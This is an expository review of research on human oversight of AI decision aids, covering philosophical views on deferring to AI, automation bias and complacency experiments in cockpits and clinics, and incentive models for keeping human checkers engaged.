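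Goldman thinks novices can seldom assess an expert's arguments directly, because most of the premises belong to the expert's field. But they can notice when one expert rebuts every point and the other never manages a reply. Speed and polish are less reliable signs of expertise, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses have both. They are even less reliable in a chatbot, which can give a wrong answer as quickly and smoothly as a right one.

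Evidence about interests is often easier to obtain. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A hospital has similar reason to be cautious about accuracy figures that come only from a program's seller.

Agreement is worth less than it seems when the sources are not independent. Goldman shows this with probabilities. Let X mean that one program reports a murmur and Y that a second program does. The two reports together are evidence of a murmur to the extent that they are likelier in patients who have one:

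P(X and Y | murmur) / P(X and Y | no murmur) = [P(X | murmur) / P(X | no murmur)] × [P(Y | X, murmur) / P(Y | X, no murmur)]

Suppose two programs each report a murmur in 90% of patients who have one and 10% of those who do not. A report from one program is then nine times more likely when the patient has a murmur than when the patient does not. If the programs err independently, reports from both are 81 times more likely. If the second program copies the first, its report adds no evidence and the ratio stays at nine. The ratio also stays at nine if the second program repeats only 80% of the first one's reports, as long as it is equally likely to repeat true and false ones. Goldman calls such a source a "non-discriminating reflector".

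When an overseer approves a program's report of a heart murmur, the odds that there is a murmur are multiplied by (1 − false alarm rate) / (1 − hit rate). If the overseer rejects 10% of correct reports (the false alarm rate) and 80% of wrong ones (the hit rate), approval multiplies the odds by 4.5. If they approve 98% of reports whether right or wrong, approval multiplies the odds by 1 and so provides no evidence of a murmur.

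Goldman suggests that track records may be the novice's best evidence, though he accepts that novices can only occasionally get them. A juror, for example, cannot look up how often an expert witness has been right. Track records are easier to get for AI systems, because a hospital can test a program on thousands of past cases. But the record supports trust only while the program and its cases stay much the same. When a program fails silently, that condition no longer holds, but the record does not change to show it.

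### Should the system's answer replace one's own reasons?

The philosophers Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski go further than Goldman. They hold that an authority's verdict should replace a person's own reasons on the matter instead of being added to them, a view called preemption. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) explains how preemption would apply to AI. The argument for it is that if a source has a track record of reliably outperforming you, giving weight to your own evidence risks making you less accurate. A doctor who overrides the 95% program at every disagreement becomes less accurate, though overriding it only on very strong evidence can help slightly.

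Under preemption, an overseer would adopt every output as their own belief and so would have nothing to check the system against. Their rate of disagreement with the system, which might otherwise have exposed a failure, would be zero however bad the system became.

A defender of preemption could reply that people can follow a verdict without forgetting their own. The doctor could write down a judgement before seeing the program's answer and then follow the program every time, while a colleague counts the disagreements. The doctor's judgement would then be evidence about the program and not about the patient. Some versions of preemption allow this, including Constantin and Grundmann's, which accepts evidence against the credibility of the source. The arrangement would preserve system-level detection but give up case-level detection entirely, and doctors might stop listening carefully if their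 answers never affected a patient's care.

Lange raises three objections to preemption, all of which he thinks are more serious for AI than for human experts:

- An authority can miss something that the user knows, and users of a statistically successful system may assume that it has already considered their reasons.
- People can become stuck with a bad authority, and AI systems show no hesitation or self-doubt that might warn them.
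- People can often reconstruct a human expert's reasons, but a doctor who gives up their own reasons for a bare output has none left.

The point about hesitation applies better to a program that displays one word than to a chatbot, which can express doubt and show its reasoning, though not always accurately.

Lange prefers a total evidence view, on which the system's output is a weighty reason that people combine with their own. In practice, his rule is to defer by default, but to withhold or reconsider deference in any of these situations:

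- The question lies outside the domain in which the system has proved itself.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

Suppose the murmur clinic has moved to its noisy building and the program's accuracy has fallen to 60% without anyone noticing. A doctor who practises preemption will now be right 60% of the time. Preemption requires deference only to a real authority, which the program no longer is, but the doctor does not know that. A doctor who follows Lange's rule will also be right 60% of the time until he or she learns that one of the four situations applies.

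Discovering that the program is making errors may take a while. It has not been proven on recordings this noisy, but only a doctor who knows how the maker tested it would realise this. To see that errors are recurring, someone has to learn the true diagnoses or count disagreements. A second program used as a check might fail on the same recordings. Listening to the heart seems to be the doctor's best chance of catching an error, since the doctor may hear a murmur that the program has reported as absent. But the program analysed the same heartbeat, so the doctor may conclude that its result already accounts for the sound, in which case the doctor should defer under Lange's rule. The rule would work better here if it also covered evidence that the system had but may have processed incorrectly.

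Lange's view is still better suited to oversight, because it holds that people should keep their own reasons and look for signs of failure. He accepts that few current systems would easily qualify as authorities. To qualify, a system would need sustained accuracy, continuing reliability checks and a way for users to notice when to stop deferring. Much of that work falls to the system's makers and the organisations that use it, because a doctor looking at one answer about one patient cannot do it.

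### When deference counts as bias

Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, divide automation bias into two kinds. In the weak kind, people follow the system without consulting accessible evidence that contradicts it, as when a doctor accepts a system's report that a heart murmur is absent without listening to the heart. In the strong kind, they consult the evidence and follow the system anyway, as when the doctor hears a murmur but still records "absent". Jovchevski and colleagues regard the weak kind as negligence. They object to the strong kind because it interferes with people's autonomy and with their duty to exercise judgement when the stakes are high.

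One objection is that strong bias may be sensible deference, because someone who is unsure of their own answer and knows that the system is usually right has good reason to follow it. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that overtrust means relying on a system more than its actual abilities warrant, regardless of how confident the person feels. They imagine a loan officer who thinks, without much confidence, that an applicant with an irregular income is creditworthy. An AI system rates the applicant as high risk. The officer knows that the system's training data contained too few gig workers but defers to the system because it has usually been accurate. They argue that if the decision turns out to be wrong, it was biased.

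The example is convincing because the officer has a specific reason to distrust the system on this applicant. Their experimental evidence is harder to interpret. In a study by Rosbach and colleagues, 28 pathology experts made 560 estimates of the share of tumour cells in tissue with AI assistance. In 67 cases they replaced their own earlier estimate with a conflicting one from the AI, which improved the result 29 times and worsened it 38 times. Some errors of this kind can be expected even when deferring is sensible. A doctor who always followed the 95% program would give up a right answer in 4% of cases, but would also correct a wrong one in 19%. The pathologists' switches made their estimates worse more often than better, which suggests overtrust, although a split of 38 to 29 could easily be due to chance.

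Another experiment, by Klingbeil and colleagues, shows more clearly that people follow AI advice against their own assessment. Players in a trust game judged how likely a partner was to cooperate. Among those who thought it very unlikely, 6% cooperated when they received no advice, compared with 44% when they received advice to cooperate that was labelled as coming from an AI. Advice labelled as coming from an expert had no significant effect.

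If overtrust is defined by a system's actual abilities, a silent failure can turn appropriate trust into overtrust. A doctor who hears a faint murmur but defers to the program that is 95% accurate is not overtrusting it. If the program's accuracy drops to 60% overnight and the doctor does the same thing the next day, the doctor is now overtrusting it, although nothing the doctor can see has changed. This definition suits researchers who know how accurate the system is, but the doctor can't use it to decide when to stop deferring.

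### When a doctor and a system disagree

Some philosophers want doctors to defer to AI when the two disagree. Pozzi and colleagues discuss Bjerring and Busch, who argue that a doctor's duty to form accurate beliefs requires following a superior system, although they worry about its effect on patient-centred care. According to other writers and official guidelines, the doctor must be able to overrule the system. Pozzi and colleagues criticise such guidelines for not specifying when the doctor should do so. They also point out that overruling a machine can cause harm. In 2015, a rollercoaster crash at the British theme park Alton Towers seriously injured five people after someone overruled a computerised safety system.

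Kempt and Nagel (2021) argue in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement* that a doctor cannot resolve a disagreement with an AI system the way two doctors can. Two doctors who disagree about a diagnosis can exchange reasons until one persuades the other or they agree to gather more evidence. Methods that show which features influenced an AI system's answer still leave the doctor to interpret them, and the doctor's own assumptions shape the interpretation. Kempt and Nagel compare the situation to asking a colleague who disagrees and then dies before explaining why. They argue that the doctor should not simply adopt the colleague's diagnosis, however good the colleague's record.

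They therefore let an AI system serve as a second opinion as long as it confirms the doctor's diagnosis. If it contradicts the diagnosis, the doctor must consult another doctor. They mainly want to keep responsibility with people, but the rule also affects accuracy. The table assumes yes-or-no diagnoses, two doctors who are each right 80% of the time, independent errors, and a second doctor who settles every disagreement.

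| | Program right in 95% of cases | Program right in 60% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under Kempt and Nagel's rule | 94% | 83% |
| Cases that need a second doctor | 23% | 44% |
| Share of agreements in which both are wrong | 1% | 14% |

Compared with always following the program, the rule does less than one percentage point worse while the program works and 23 points better after it fails. Nobody has to know whether the program is working. The extra work for second doctors also nearly doubles after the failure, which someone is likely to notice. In reality the gain would be smaller, because two doctors tend to miss the same faint murmurs.

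The rule depends on the first doctor reaching a diagnosis independently. In *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, a blog post about their proposal, Kempt and Nagel (2021) admit that doctors may let the system go first and then fit their own diagnosis to it. The rule gives them a motive to do this, since agreeing closes the case and disagreeing means finding a colleague. If they gave in every time, accuracy would fall to the program's own 60%. Kempt and Nagel suggest appealing to doctors' ethics and using systems that only react to a doctor's diagnosis, but only the second measure would make copying difficult.

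Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, argue that agreement between a doctor and a program also needs further justification. The two may reach the same answer for different reasons or by coincidence, and both may be wrong. On their view, if disagreement calls for another doctor, so does agreement, and then the rule no longer saves the time it was expected to. They take this as a considerable reason to reject the rule. The table's figures support their worry mainly for a failing system, since the doctor and the program are both wrong in only 1% of agreements while the program works but in 14% after it fails. A clinic could keep most of the time saved by sending a random sample of agreements to a second doctor, and could send more if the sample contained many errors.

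Pozzi and colleagues add the practical objections that an emergency may leave no time for a second opinion and that the second doctor may recommend a third option. In their example, a 75-year-old patient has a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. An imaginary AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while the doctor, Dr. Parker, prefers to monitor the patient without treatment. Both may accept that the scan shows a clot, but Dr. Parker can see that the patient is stable and knows that the patient fears bleeding after bad experiences with the drugs. The system gives more weight to the danger of the clot, while Dr. Parker gives more weight to the danger of the treatment. Dr. Parker might settle on a short course of blood thinners, which neither had first proposed.

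Disagreements like this one are partly about evidence, risk and what the patient values, so greater accuracy would not necessarily resolve them. They also make oversight harder to measure. Calculating a hit rate requires classing each decision as right or wrong, and an auditor who counted Dr. Parker's choice as a false alarm would be treating a difference in priorities as an error.

*I'm afraid I can't let you do that, Doctor* (Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel, 2022) distinguishes three kinds of conflict between a doctor and an AI system. A conflict is a mistake if the doctor is at fault, a malfunction if the system is at fault, and a meaningful disagreement if both positions are reasonable and the doctor can understand how the system might have reached its answer. In the paper's example of a malfunction, a system misreads a scan and reports late-stage breast cancer in a patient with no complaints,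 so the error soon comes to light. The errors of a program that misses faint heart murmurs would be less implausible. They would look like reasonable differences of opinion, so the doctor could not tell which kind of conflict it was.

Kempt and colleagues would let the doctor overrule the system but require reasons for doing so. That requirement would discourage careless overrides, but it would also work against doctors who sense that something is wrong and cannot explain why. Pozzi and colleagues regard that kind of trained "gut feeling" as valuable knowledge. Whether it should be exempt from this requirement depends on how often such feelings turn out to be right, which a clinic could find out by recording them and checking the diagnoses later.

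## Laboratory studies of watching for rare failures

A doctor's sense that something is wrong can expose a program's error only if the doctor is still paying attention to the patient. Decades before hospitals used AI, researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, were asking how long such attention lasts. They studied radar operators, plant controllers and pilots, whose equipment seldom failed.

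### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), is the classic statement of the problem. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, where designers saw operators as unreliable and automated whatever they could. Operators were left with the tasks nobody knew how to automate, chiefly monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it failed. Bainbridge argued that automation makes both tasks harder.

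Bainbridge cited Norman Mackworth's vigilance research, in which people watched a pointer move around a dial and reported its occasional double jumps. After about half an hour, they missed more of them. She concluded that people cannot keep watching for unlikely abnormalities, so automatic alarms have to do it. But then someone must notice when the alarms fail, and operators will not monitor the alarms closely either once they have worked well for a long time. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

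Even an alert operator may be unable to check the computer. A company installs it because it decides faster than a person and considers more factors, so nobody can confirm in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". Philosophers doubt for similar reasons that people can judge a source that knows more than they do.

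Taking over requires skills that monitoring does not exercise, and an emergency demands more skill than ordinary work. An experienced controller can bring a process smoothly to a new level, but without practice will overshoot and have to correct, as a beginner does. Knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades, and new staff may never acquire it. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants depended on the skills of people who had once run them by hand.

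Operators need an up-to-date picture of the process to take over when automation fails. Manual controllers would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but someone who has only been monitoring must build that picture during the emergency. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. Endsley and Kiris confirmed it in a 1995 experiment on navigation decisions, in which people who had understood the situation less well under automation took longer to decide once the automated adviser failed. The problem matters most in continuous tasks such as flying. It matters less for a doctor who rejects an answer from a program that detects heart murmurs, because the doctor can start the examination again with a stethoscope.

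Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". A program that keeps displaying "absent" after it has begun to miss murmurs gives no obvious sign that it is failing.

Her final irony was that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators so seldom get to practise. *The Institutional Window* (2026) expresses this as a formula for the smallest share of cases, h, in which people must stay engaged if their skill is not to decline:

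h = γ / (φπ + γ)

If people learn from handling the AI's failures twice as fast as their unused skill fades, they must stay engaged in 56% of cases when the AI fails 40% of the time, and in 91% when it fails 5% of the time. These figures assume that people learn only from failures. The paper's extended model allows them to learn from checking correct answers too. If checking a correct answer teaches half as much as handling a failure, the figures become 42% and 49%. A more reliable AI still requires more engagement, but the difference is much smaller. Researchers have since measured a loss of skill among doctors who work with AI, but not the model's rates of learning and fading.

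### Experiments in simulated cockpits

Bainbridge offered an argument with little data of her own. The main experimental test of complacency came ten years later. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people used a simple flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. In the main experiment, participants steered and managed fuel while an automatic routine monitored the engine gauges and dealt with malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which participants had to catch.

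For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either 87.5% or about 56%. For others, it alternated between the two levels every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were much worse at catching what it missed than people whose routine varied. Overall, they caught about 33% of these malfunctions, compared with 82% in the other group. In a second experiment, where monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference.

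A program that works steadily for eight months and then deteriorates resembles the constant condition until it fails. The variable condition is less familiar, since few organisations would buy a system whose reliability swung every ten minutes. But people in that condition still caught most failures while doing two other tasks, so workload alone cannot explain why the constant group missed so many.

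That experiment had several failures in every session. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, let the automation fail only once in a 30-minute session. People who also had to steer and manage fuel were more likely to catch the failure if it came in the first ten minutes than in the last ten. They were also worse at catching it than people who had monitored the engine without automation. A group that did only a simple visual watching task showed the same decline over time. But people who only monitored the engine gauges caught the failure equally well early and late.

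These results support Bainbridge's worry about monitoring, but not the half-hour limit as a general rule. People can monitor a fairly complex display for 30 minutes if that is their only job, but their performance declines when the display is dull or other work competes for their attention. Wohleber (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, cites a drone simulation in which people became worse at detecting threat warnings within about 32 minutes, but considers it unclear whether this also happens in more complex work, where switching between tasks might let attention recover. The 1996 experiment shows that switching does not always prevent the decline. People in driving simulators have also become worse at spotting hazards over a 40-minute trip in a partly automated car, a task similar to that of the safety driver in Uber's fatal 2018 crash.

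In *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998), 25 airline pilots flew a simulator whose automation sometimes failed without warning, for instance by not loading a new altitude correctly. The pilots missed about 55% of these failures, although the failures were visible on their instruments. When the system falsely reported an engine fire, the pilots shut the engine down even though the other engine instruments looked normal. Some later remembered confirming signs that had never appeared. An auditor who relied on the pilots' own accounts would therefore have overestimated how much they checked.

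The researchers told some of the pilots that they would have to account for their performance, but this made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors, though this is only a correlation, and careful pilots may simply be the ones who feel accountable. In a later experiment with students, published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that making people accountable for accuracy did reduce errors, so the effect seems to depend on who is held accountable and how.

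All the pilots in the 1998 study had automation, so the study could not show how many of the failures they would have caught without it. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared students with and without automation. Eighty students monitored gauges in a simulated flight task, and half of them also had a computer that pointed out events and recommended responses. The students knew that the gauges were always right and that the computer could be wrong. On six events the computer gave no alert. Students without the computer responded correctly to 97% of these events, and students with it to 59%. On six other occasions the computer made a recommendation that the gauges contradicted, and students followed it 65% of the time.

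The 97% is the rate without the computer's help, so the 38-point gap measures how much worse people did with it on the cases it got wrong. That is about two more missed events per student. The aid could still have been useful overall, because an aid can prevent more errors elsewhere than it causes. Students in a laboratory have less reason than pilots to care about a missed event, but the pilots' 55% suggests that professional training does not solve the problem.

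### Why people miss what they could see

In all of these experiments, anyone who read the right instrument and took it seriously could detect the failure. Participants needed no rare expertise, and the 97% baseline confirms that the task was easy. Lack of knowledge therefore explains almost none of the misses, which came from inattention or unwillingness to believe the instruments.

Parasuraman and Manzey argue in their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, that people with several tasks shift attention from the one that automation seems to be handling to those that need them. On this account, people then miss failures that the automation does not signal, and they accept wrong advice without checking it against other evidence. Complacency persisted even when experimenters moved the engine gauges to the centre of the screen, where people were already looking as they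 steered, so attention can lapse while the eyes stay on the display.

Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency among experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice does not cure it. They also concluded that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions do not prevent it. However, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey showed in 2008 that people who had seen an aid fail during training checked it more afterwards, but were still at risk of following a wrong diagnosis.

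Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that a missed failure does not prove complacency. Someone with several jobs should check a reliable instrument less often than an unreliable one, and anyone who checks only occasionally will miss some failures. To show that people check too little, a researcher must first work out how often they should check. The objection is sound, and few of the early experiments met it, but a missed failure goes uncorrected whether or not the person who missed it was to blame.

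Checking less can reduce errors while a system is reliable but increase them when it starts making many mistakes. Suppose an overseer catches 80% of wrong decisions and flags 10% of right ones. Attention then falls as much as in the students' experiment, from 97 to 59, and the overseer accepts every decision that gets no attention. The hit rate falls to 49% and the false alarm rate to 6%. If the system is wrong 2% of the time, errors after the check fall from 102 per 1,000 decisions to 70, because the overseer overturns fewer right decisions. If the system's error rate then jumps to 40%, the inattentive overseer leaves 242 errors per 1,000, compared with 140 for an attentive one.

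Errors by modern AI can be harder to recognize than those in the cockpit experiments, where a gauge plainly showed the right answer. The physicians in Schlicker and colleagues' heart-sound experiment had no such gauge, and might miss an error through inattention or because the sound was hard to interpret. Results from such studies therefore cannot be compared directly with the 33% or 59% from the simulators. The simulator experiments also scored responses to single events, so they are evidence about whether people detect errors in individual cases. They did not test whether participants could tell that the automation as a whole had become less reliable.

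### Paying people to keep checking

*The Human-AI Contracting Paradox* (Bastani and Cachon, 2025) analyses how an employer might pay people for the effort of checking an AI's work. The employer cannot see how hard someone checks, and so pays for accurate results. When the AI is usually right, a worker who approves everything earns almost as much as one who checks. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves a more general version of this result.

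The core of the argument needs only one inequality. As before, e is the error rate and H the hit rate, here of a worker who checks. Let k be what a check costs the worker in time and tedium, and R the bonus for each right final answer. Checking raises the chance of a right answer by e × H, so it pays the worker only if

R > k / (e × H)

If the error rate halves, the bonus must double. The table assumes that a check costs the worker $1 and catches 80% of errors, that the worker never changes a right answer to a wrong one, and that each remaining error costs the employer $1,000. All amounts except the bonus are averages per decision.

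| AI's error rate | Bonus needed per right answer | Bonus paid | Errors plus bonus, with checking | Errors, with no checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $3.13 | $2.88 | $83 | $400 |
| 8% | $15.63 | $15.38 | $31 | $80 |
| 4% | $31.25 | $31.00 | $39 | $40 |
| 2% | $62.50 | $62.25 | $66 | $20 |

At a 2% error rate, a check that costs the worker $1 would save the employer $16 on average. The employer still does better without the check, because the bonus goes mostly to answers the AI would have got right anyway. The employer in this example would also prefer an AI that is wrong 8% of the time to one that is wrong 4% of the time, because the total cost is $31 rather than $39. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, Bastani and Cachon's model predicts that companies may, among other responses, rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable AI that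 keeps people engaged.

Yin and colleagues show that no bonus scheme can remove the problem if it depends only on whether final answers are right. For simple schemes and workers who care only about average pay, the cost grows at least in proportion to 1/e. For any scheme that rewards accuracy, the cost still grows without limit, though the proven minimum rises only with the logarithm of 1/e. The proofs assume that pay cannot fall below zero, so the employer cannot recover the money through fines.

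They do not cover a bounty for each verified correction. In the table's last row, the employer would pay a $62.50 bounty on only 1.6% of decisions, or about $1 per decision on average. But the employer would have to determine the correct answer whenever the worker changed one, and few people would take a job with long stretches of unpaid checking.

In the model, only money motivates people, and the laboratory evidence gives reason to doubt that. People whose only job was to monitor caught failures efficiently without a bonus that rose with reliability, and pilots who felt responsible checked more than other pilots. The model does explain well why a company that pays for results and gives people other work should expect checking to fade. In Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon recommends making inspection quicker and easier, which would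 lower k.

Bonuses can also fail to make workers check when an AI suddenly gets worse. Suppose a worker earns $10 for each correct decision and the AI is wrong 4% of the time. If checking a decision takes effort worth $1 to the worker but adds only 32 cents to the expected bonus, the worker stops checking. If the error rate then jumps to 40%, checking would add $3.20, but the worker can't see the change in the AI's decisions without checking them. The choice to check depends on the error rate the worker believes in, and *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) includes such mistaken beliefs about the AI's ability in a model of effort. The worker would probably notice the total bonus falling from about $960 to $600 per 100 decisions. But an employer who can calculate that bonus has already counted the AI's errors and doesn't need the worker to discover the failure.

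Bastani and Cachon's work also supports using AI that is predictably good at some tasks and predictably bad at others. If all the errors of the system with a 2% error rate fell in a recognisable tenth of cases, its error rate there would be 20%, and a bonus of $6.25 on those cases alone would be enough to get people to check them. But if a fault spread errors to the other nine tenths, those errors would go unchecked.

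Yin and colleagues propose planting errors instead. The employer makes the AI give a wrong answer in a small, random share of cases and pays a bonus for each planted error the worker corrects. With the table's figures, planting errors in 5% of cases and paying $25 for each correction costs about $1 per decision in bonuses, however accurate the AI becomes. The worker also keeps checking when the AI itself fails, because the bonus does not depend on how often it failed before.

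Bainbridge rejected artificial failures in 1983, arguing that operators would stop trusting the system. In Yin and colleagues' scheme, workers know that some errors are planted and how often, which should limit the damage to trust. The employer can also reuse the AI's real past mistakes so that planted errors look natural. So far the researchers have tested the scheme only on simulated workers who respond to money exactly as the theory assumes. A clinic that adopted it would also have to keep every planted "absent" out of patients' records.

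## Experiments that give professionals occasional wrong advice

A radiologist who doubts an AI system's reading of a mammogram has only the mammogram to check it against, whereas the students in the flight simulator had a gauge that was always right. To test professionals in the radiologist's position, researchers show them cases with known correct answers, along with advice on each one. The researchers plant errors in some of the advice, or include cases that a real system got wrong, and measure how often people still answer those cases correctly. This share, called the correction rate, is hard to interpret without knowing how often people get the same cases right without advice.

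### Mammograms with planted errors

The best-known early result comes from Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what a patient needs next. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, which the radiologists believed was from an AI system but the researchers had chosen. The suggestions were right for the first 10 mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

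| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the society that publishes the journal. All three groups scored about the same when the AI's suggestion was right, so a manager who checked only those cases could not have told the inexperienced radiologists from the very experienced ones.

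The radiologists never rated the mammograms without advice, a limitation the researchers acknowledged, as Diagnostic Imaging reported. The fall from 80% to 20% therefore does not show how much harm the wrong advice did. If the inexperienced group would have been right 60% of the time alone, right suggestions raised their accuracy by 20 points and wrong ones lowered it by 40. If they would have been right only 40% of the time, wrong suggestions lowered it by just 20 points. And if the 12 cases were harder than the rest, some of the gap would have existed without any advice. The comparison by experience has the same weakness, since the veterans may have resisted bad suggestions better or may have been better at reading mammograms.

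In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) also points out that the 30% error rate was far above that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the answers. People would not necessarily catch more errors under real conditions, though. Those in the flight simulators were worse at catching a single failure when it came after a long stretch of faultless automation.

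Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, did measure a baseline. Ten readers from the UK's NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms alone and then again six weeks later with a commercial AI product. The set included 14 cancers the product had missed and 14 cancer-free cases it had wrongly flagged. The median reader found 71% of the cancers the product had missed when reading alone, and 39% when reading with the AI. This 32-point drop is close to the 38-point drop among students in the flight simulator when their computer gave no alert, although the readers were specialists doing their own job.

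The AI's false alarms had the opposite effect. Readers correctly cleared 21% of those cases without the AI and 39% with it, possibly because the product gives each suspicious spot a score out of 100, and a low score can reassure readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram on which the AI marked three spots, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers flagged it without the AI, and two did with it. Another possibility is that readers became less inclined to flag anything, which would make them more accurate on healthy women and less accurate on cancers the AI missed.

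Neither mammography experiment shows whether AI helps screening overall, because the researchers deliberately put many errors in the tests. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women that Sánchez reviews, screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two radiologists. An AI system can therefore make radiologists less likely to catch the cancers it misses and still increase the total number found.

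### Answers before and after advice

Researchers can also measure the baseline within a single session by asking people for an answer, showing them the advice and asking again. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, did this with 54 radiography students and 40 qualified radiographers, the staff who take X-rays. They used a real AI that had done well on its laboratory test images but was right on only 12 of 21 examinations of hospital patients. Each participant judged three examinations, first alone, then with a heat map of the areas that had influenced the AI, and finally with the AI's diagnosis and stated confidence.

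When the AI was wrong, students' accuracy fell from 59.0% to 49.4%, and radiographers' from 68.6% to 64.3%. Both results are uncertain because many participants viewed the X-rays on a phone. The radiographers also made only 39 final decisions on those examinations, so their fall amounts to fewer than two decisions. When the AI was right, accuracy across both groups rose from 49.2% to 62.6%. Participants working alone did better on the examinations the AI got wrong than on those it got right, which should have made its mistakes easier to catch, but its advice still seems to have misled some of the students.

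A larger experiment gives a different impression of how much professionals defer. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, 2025), 223 dermatologists used a slider to judge whether each of 24 skin lesions was benign or malignant. They then saw advice, which they knew was about 80% accurate, and could move the slider again. The advice was wrong on five lesions.

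The dermatologists mostly kept their own answers. Their accuracy fell from 51% to 44% after they saw wrong advice and rose from 67% to 70% after they saw correct advice. Overall, it rose by about one percentage point, to 65%, while the advice alone was right 79% of the time. By the break-even formula, corrections at these rates would lead to fewer errors than the advice alone only if the AI were wrong in more than about 40% of cases, and this AI was wrong in 21%.

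The dermatologists' caution was not very selective. When they started with the right answer and received wrong advice, they abandoned their answer 14% of the time (82 of 569 cases). When they started with a wrong answer and received right advice, they corrected it only 10% of the time (139 of 1,384). The scoring exaggerates this difference because it counted sliders left near the middle as wrong, which made a right answer easier to lose than to gain. However, they relied slightly more on right advice than on wrong advice when reliance was measured by how far they moved the slider.

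Küper's data also show why a missing baseline matters. The researchers chose the lesions with wrong advice at random, but these happened to be harder. Final answers were correct for 44% of them and 70% of the others, and about 16 points of that roughly 26-point gap existed before anyone saw any advice. Someone who saw only the final answers would attribute the whole gap to the advice.

Radiologists also undervalue good advice. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, but extra information about the patient did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own evidence. Kong and colleagues assumed the same two mistakes in their model of shared evidence, though their data clearly supported only the first.

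### Doctors and language models

Someone reading a mammogram can inspect the spot that a program marks, but Sánchez suggests that checking a language model's fluent written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making the diagnosis oneself. The trials so far fit this idea, but none has tested it directly.

In one randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 doctors worked through six written cases and could consult a language model whenever they liked. Some received the model's normal suggestions. Others received suggestions with serious errors deliberately inserted in three of the cases, and these doctors reasoned less accurately. All 44 had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which was evidently not enough to prevent this effect. Because every doctor had taken the course, the trial can't show whether it reduced the effect.

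In another trial, doctors instead had access to a model whose advice was mostly good. Fifty doctors diagnosed complex written cases using their usual reference sources, and half of them could also use GPT-4, a model now several generations old. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Doctors may have written poor prompts or dismissed suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial did not examine why they gained so little.

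*Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) tested 59 nurses and 9 physicians recruited through a paid online panel. Each participant read 21 short cases with a diagnosis and recommendation written by a language model, and accepted or rejected each recommendation. A physician had confirmed which recommendations were right, and 11 of the 21 were wrong.

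Participants rejected half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748) and about 16% of the right ones. In signal detection theory, these are the hit rate and the false alarm rate, and they give a d′ of about 1, which means participants could distinguish good advice from bad, but only weakly. The researchers assumed a rejection in the 50 cases where participants did not record a response within a time limit, but leaving those out changes the rates by only a few points.

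The study did not ask participants to diagnose the cases themselves, so a nurse who accepted a wrong recommendation may have deferred to the AI against her own judgement, or may have had no better idea. Participants did not clearly get better with practice, even though they learned after every case whether the recommendation had been right and gained or lost points accordingly. They accepted the first wrong recommendation 41% of the time, which was less often than they accepted wrong recommendations overall, though the cases differed in content.

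### The same wrong grade from a colleague or an AI

People also follow bad advice from other people. To test whether the AI label itself matters, researchers have to keep the mistake the same and change only its supposed source. Sánchez describes one such experiment with doctors, in which wrong advice reduced diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount whether it was attributed to an AI or a human expert.

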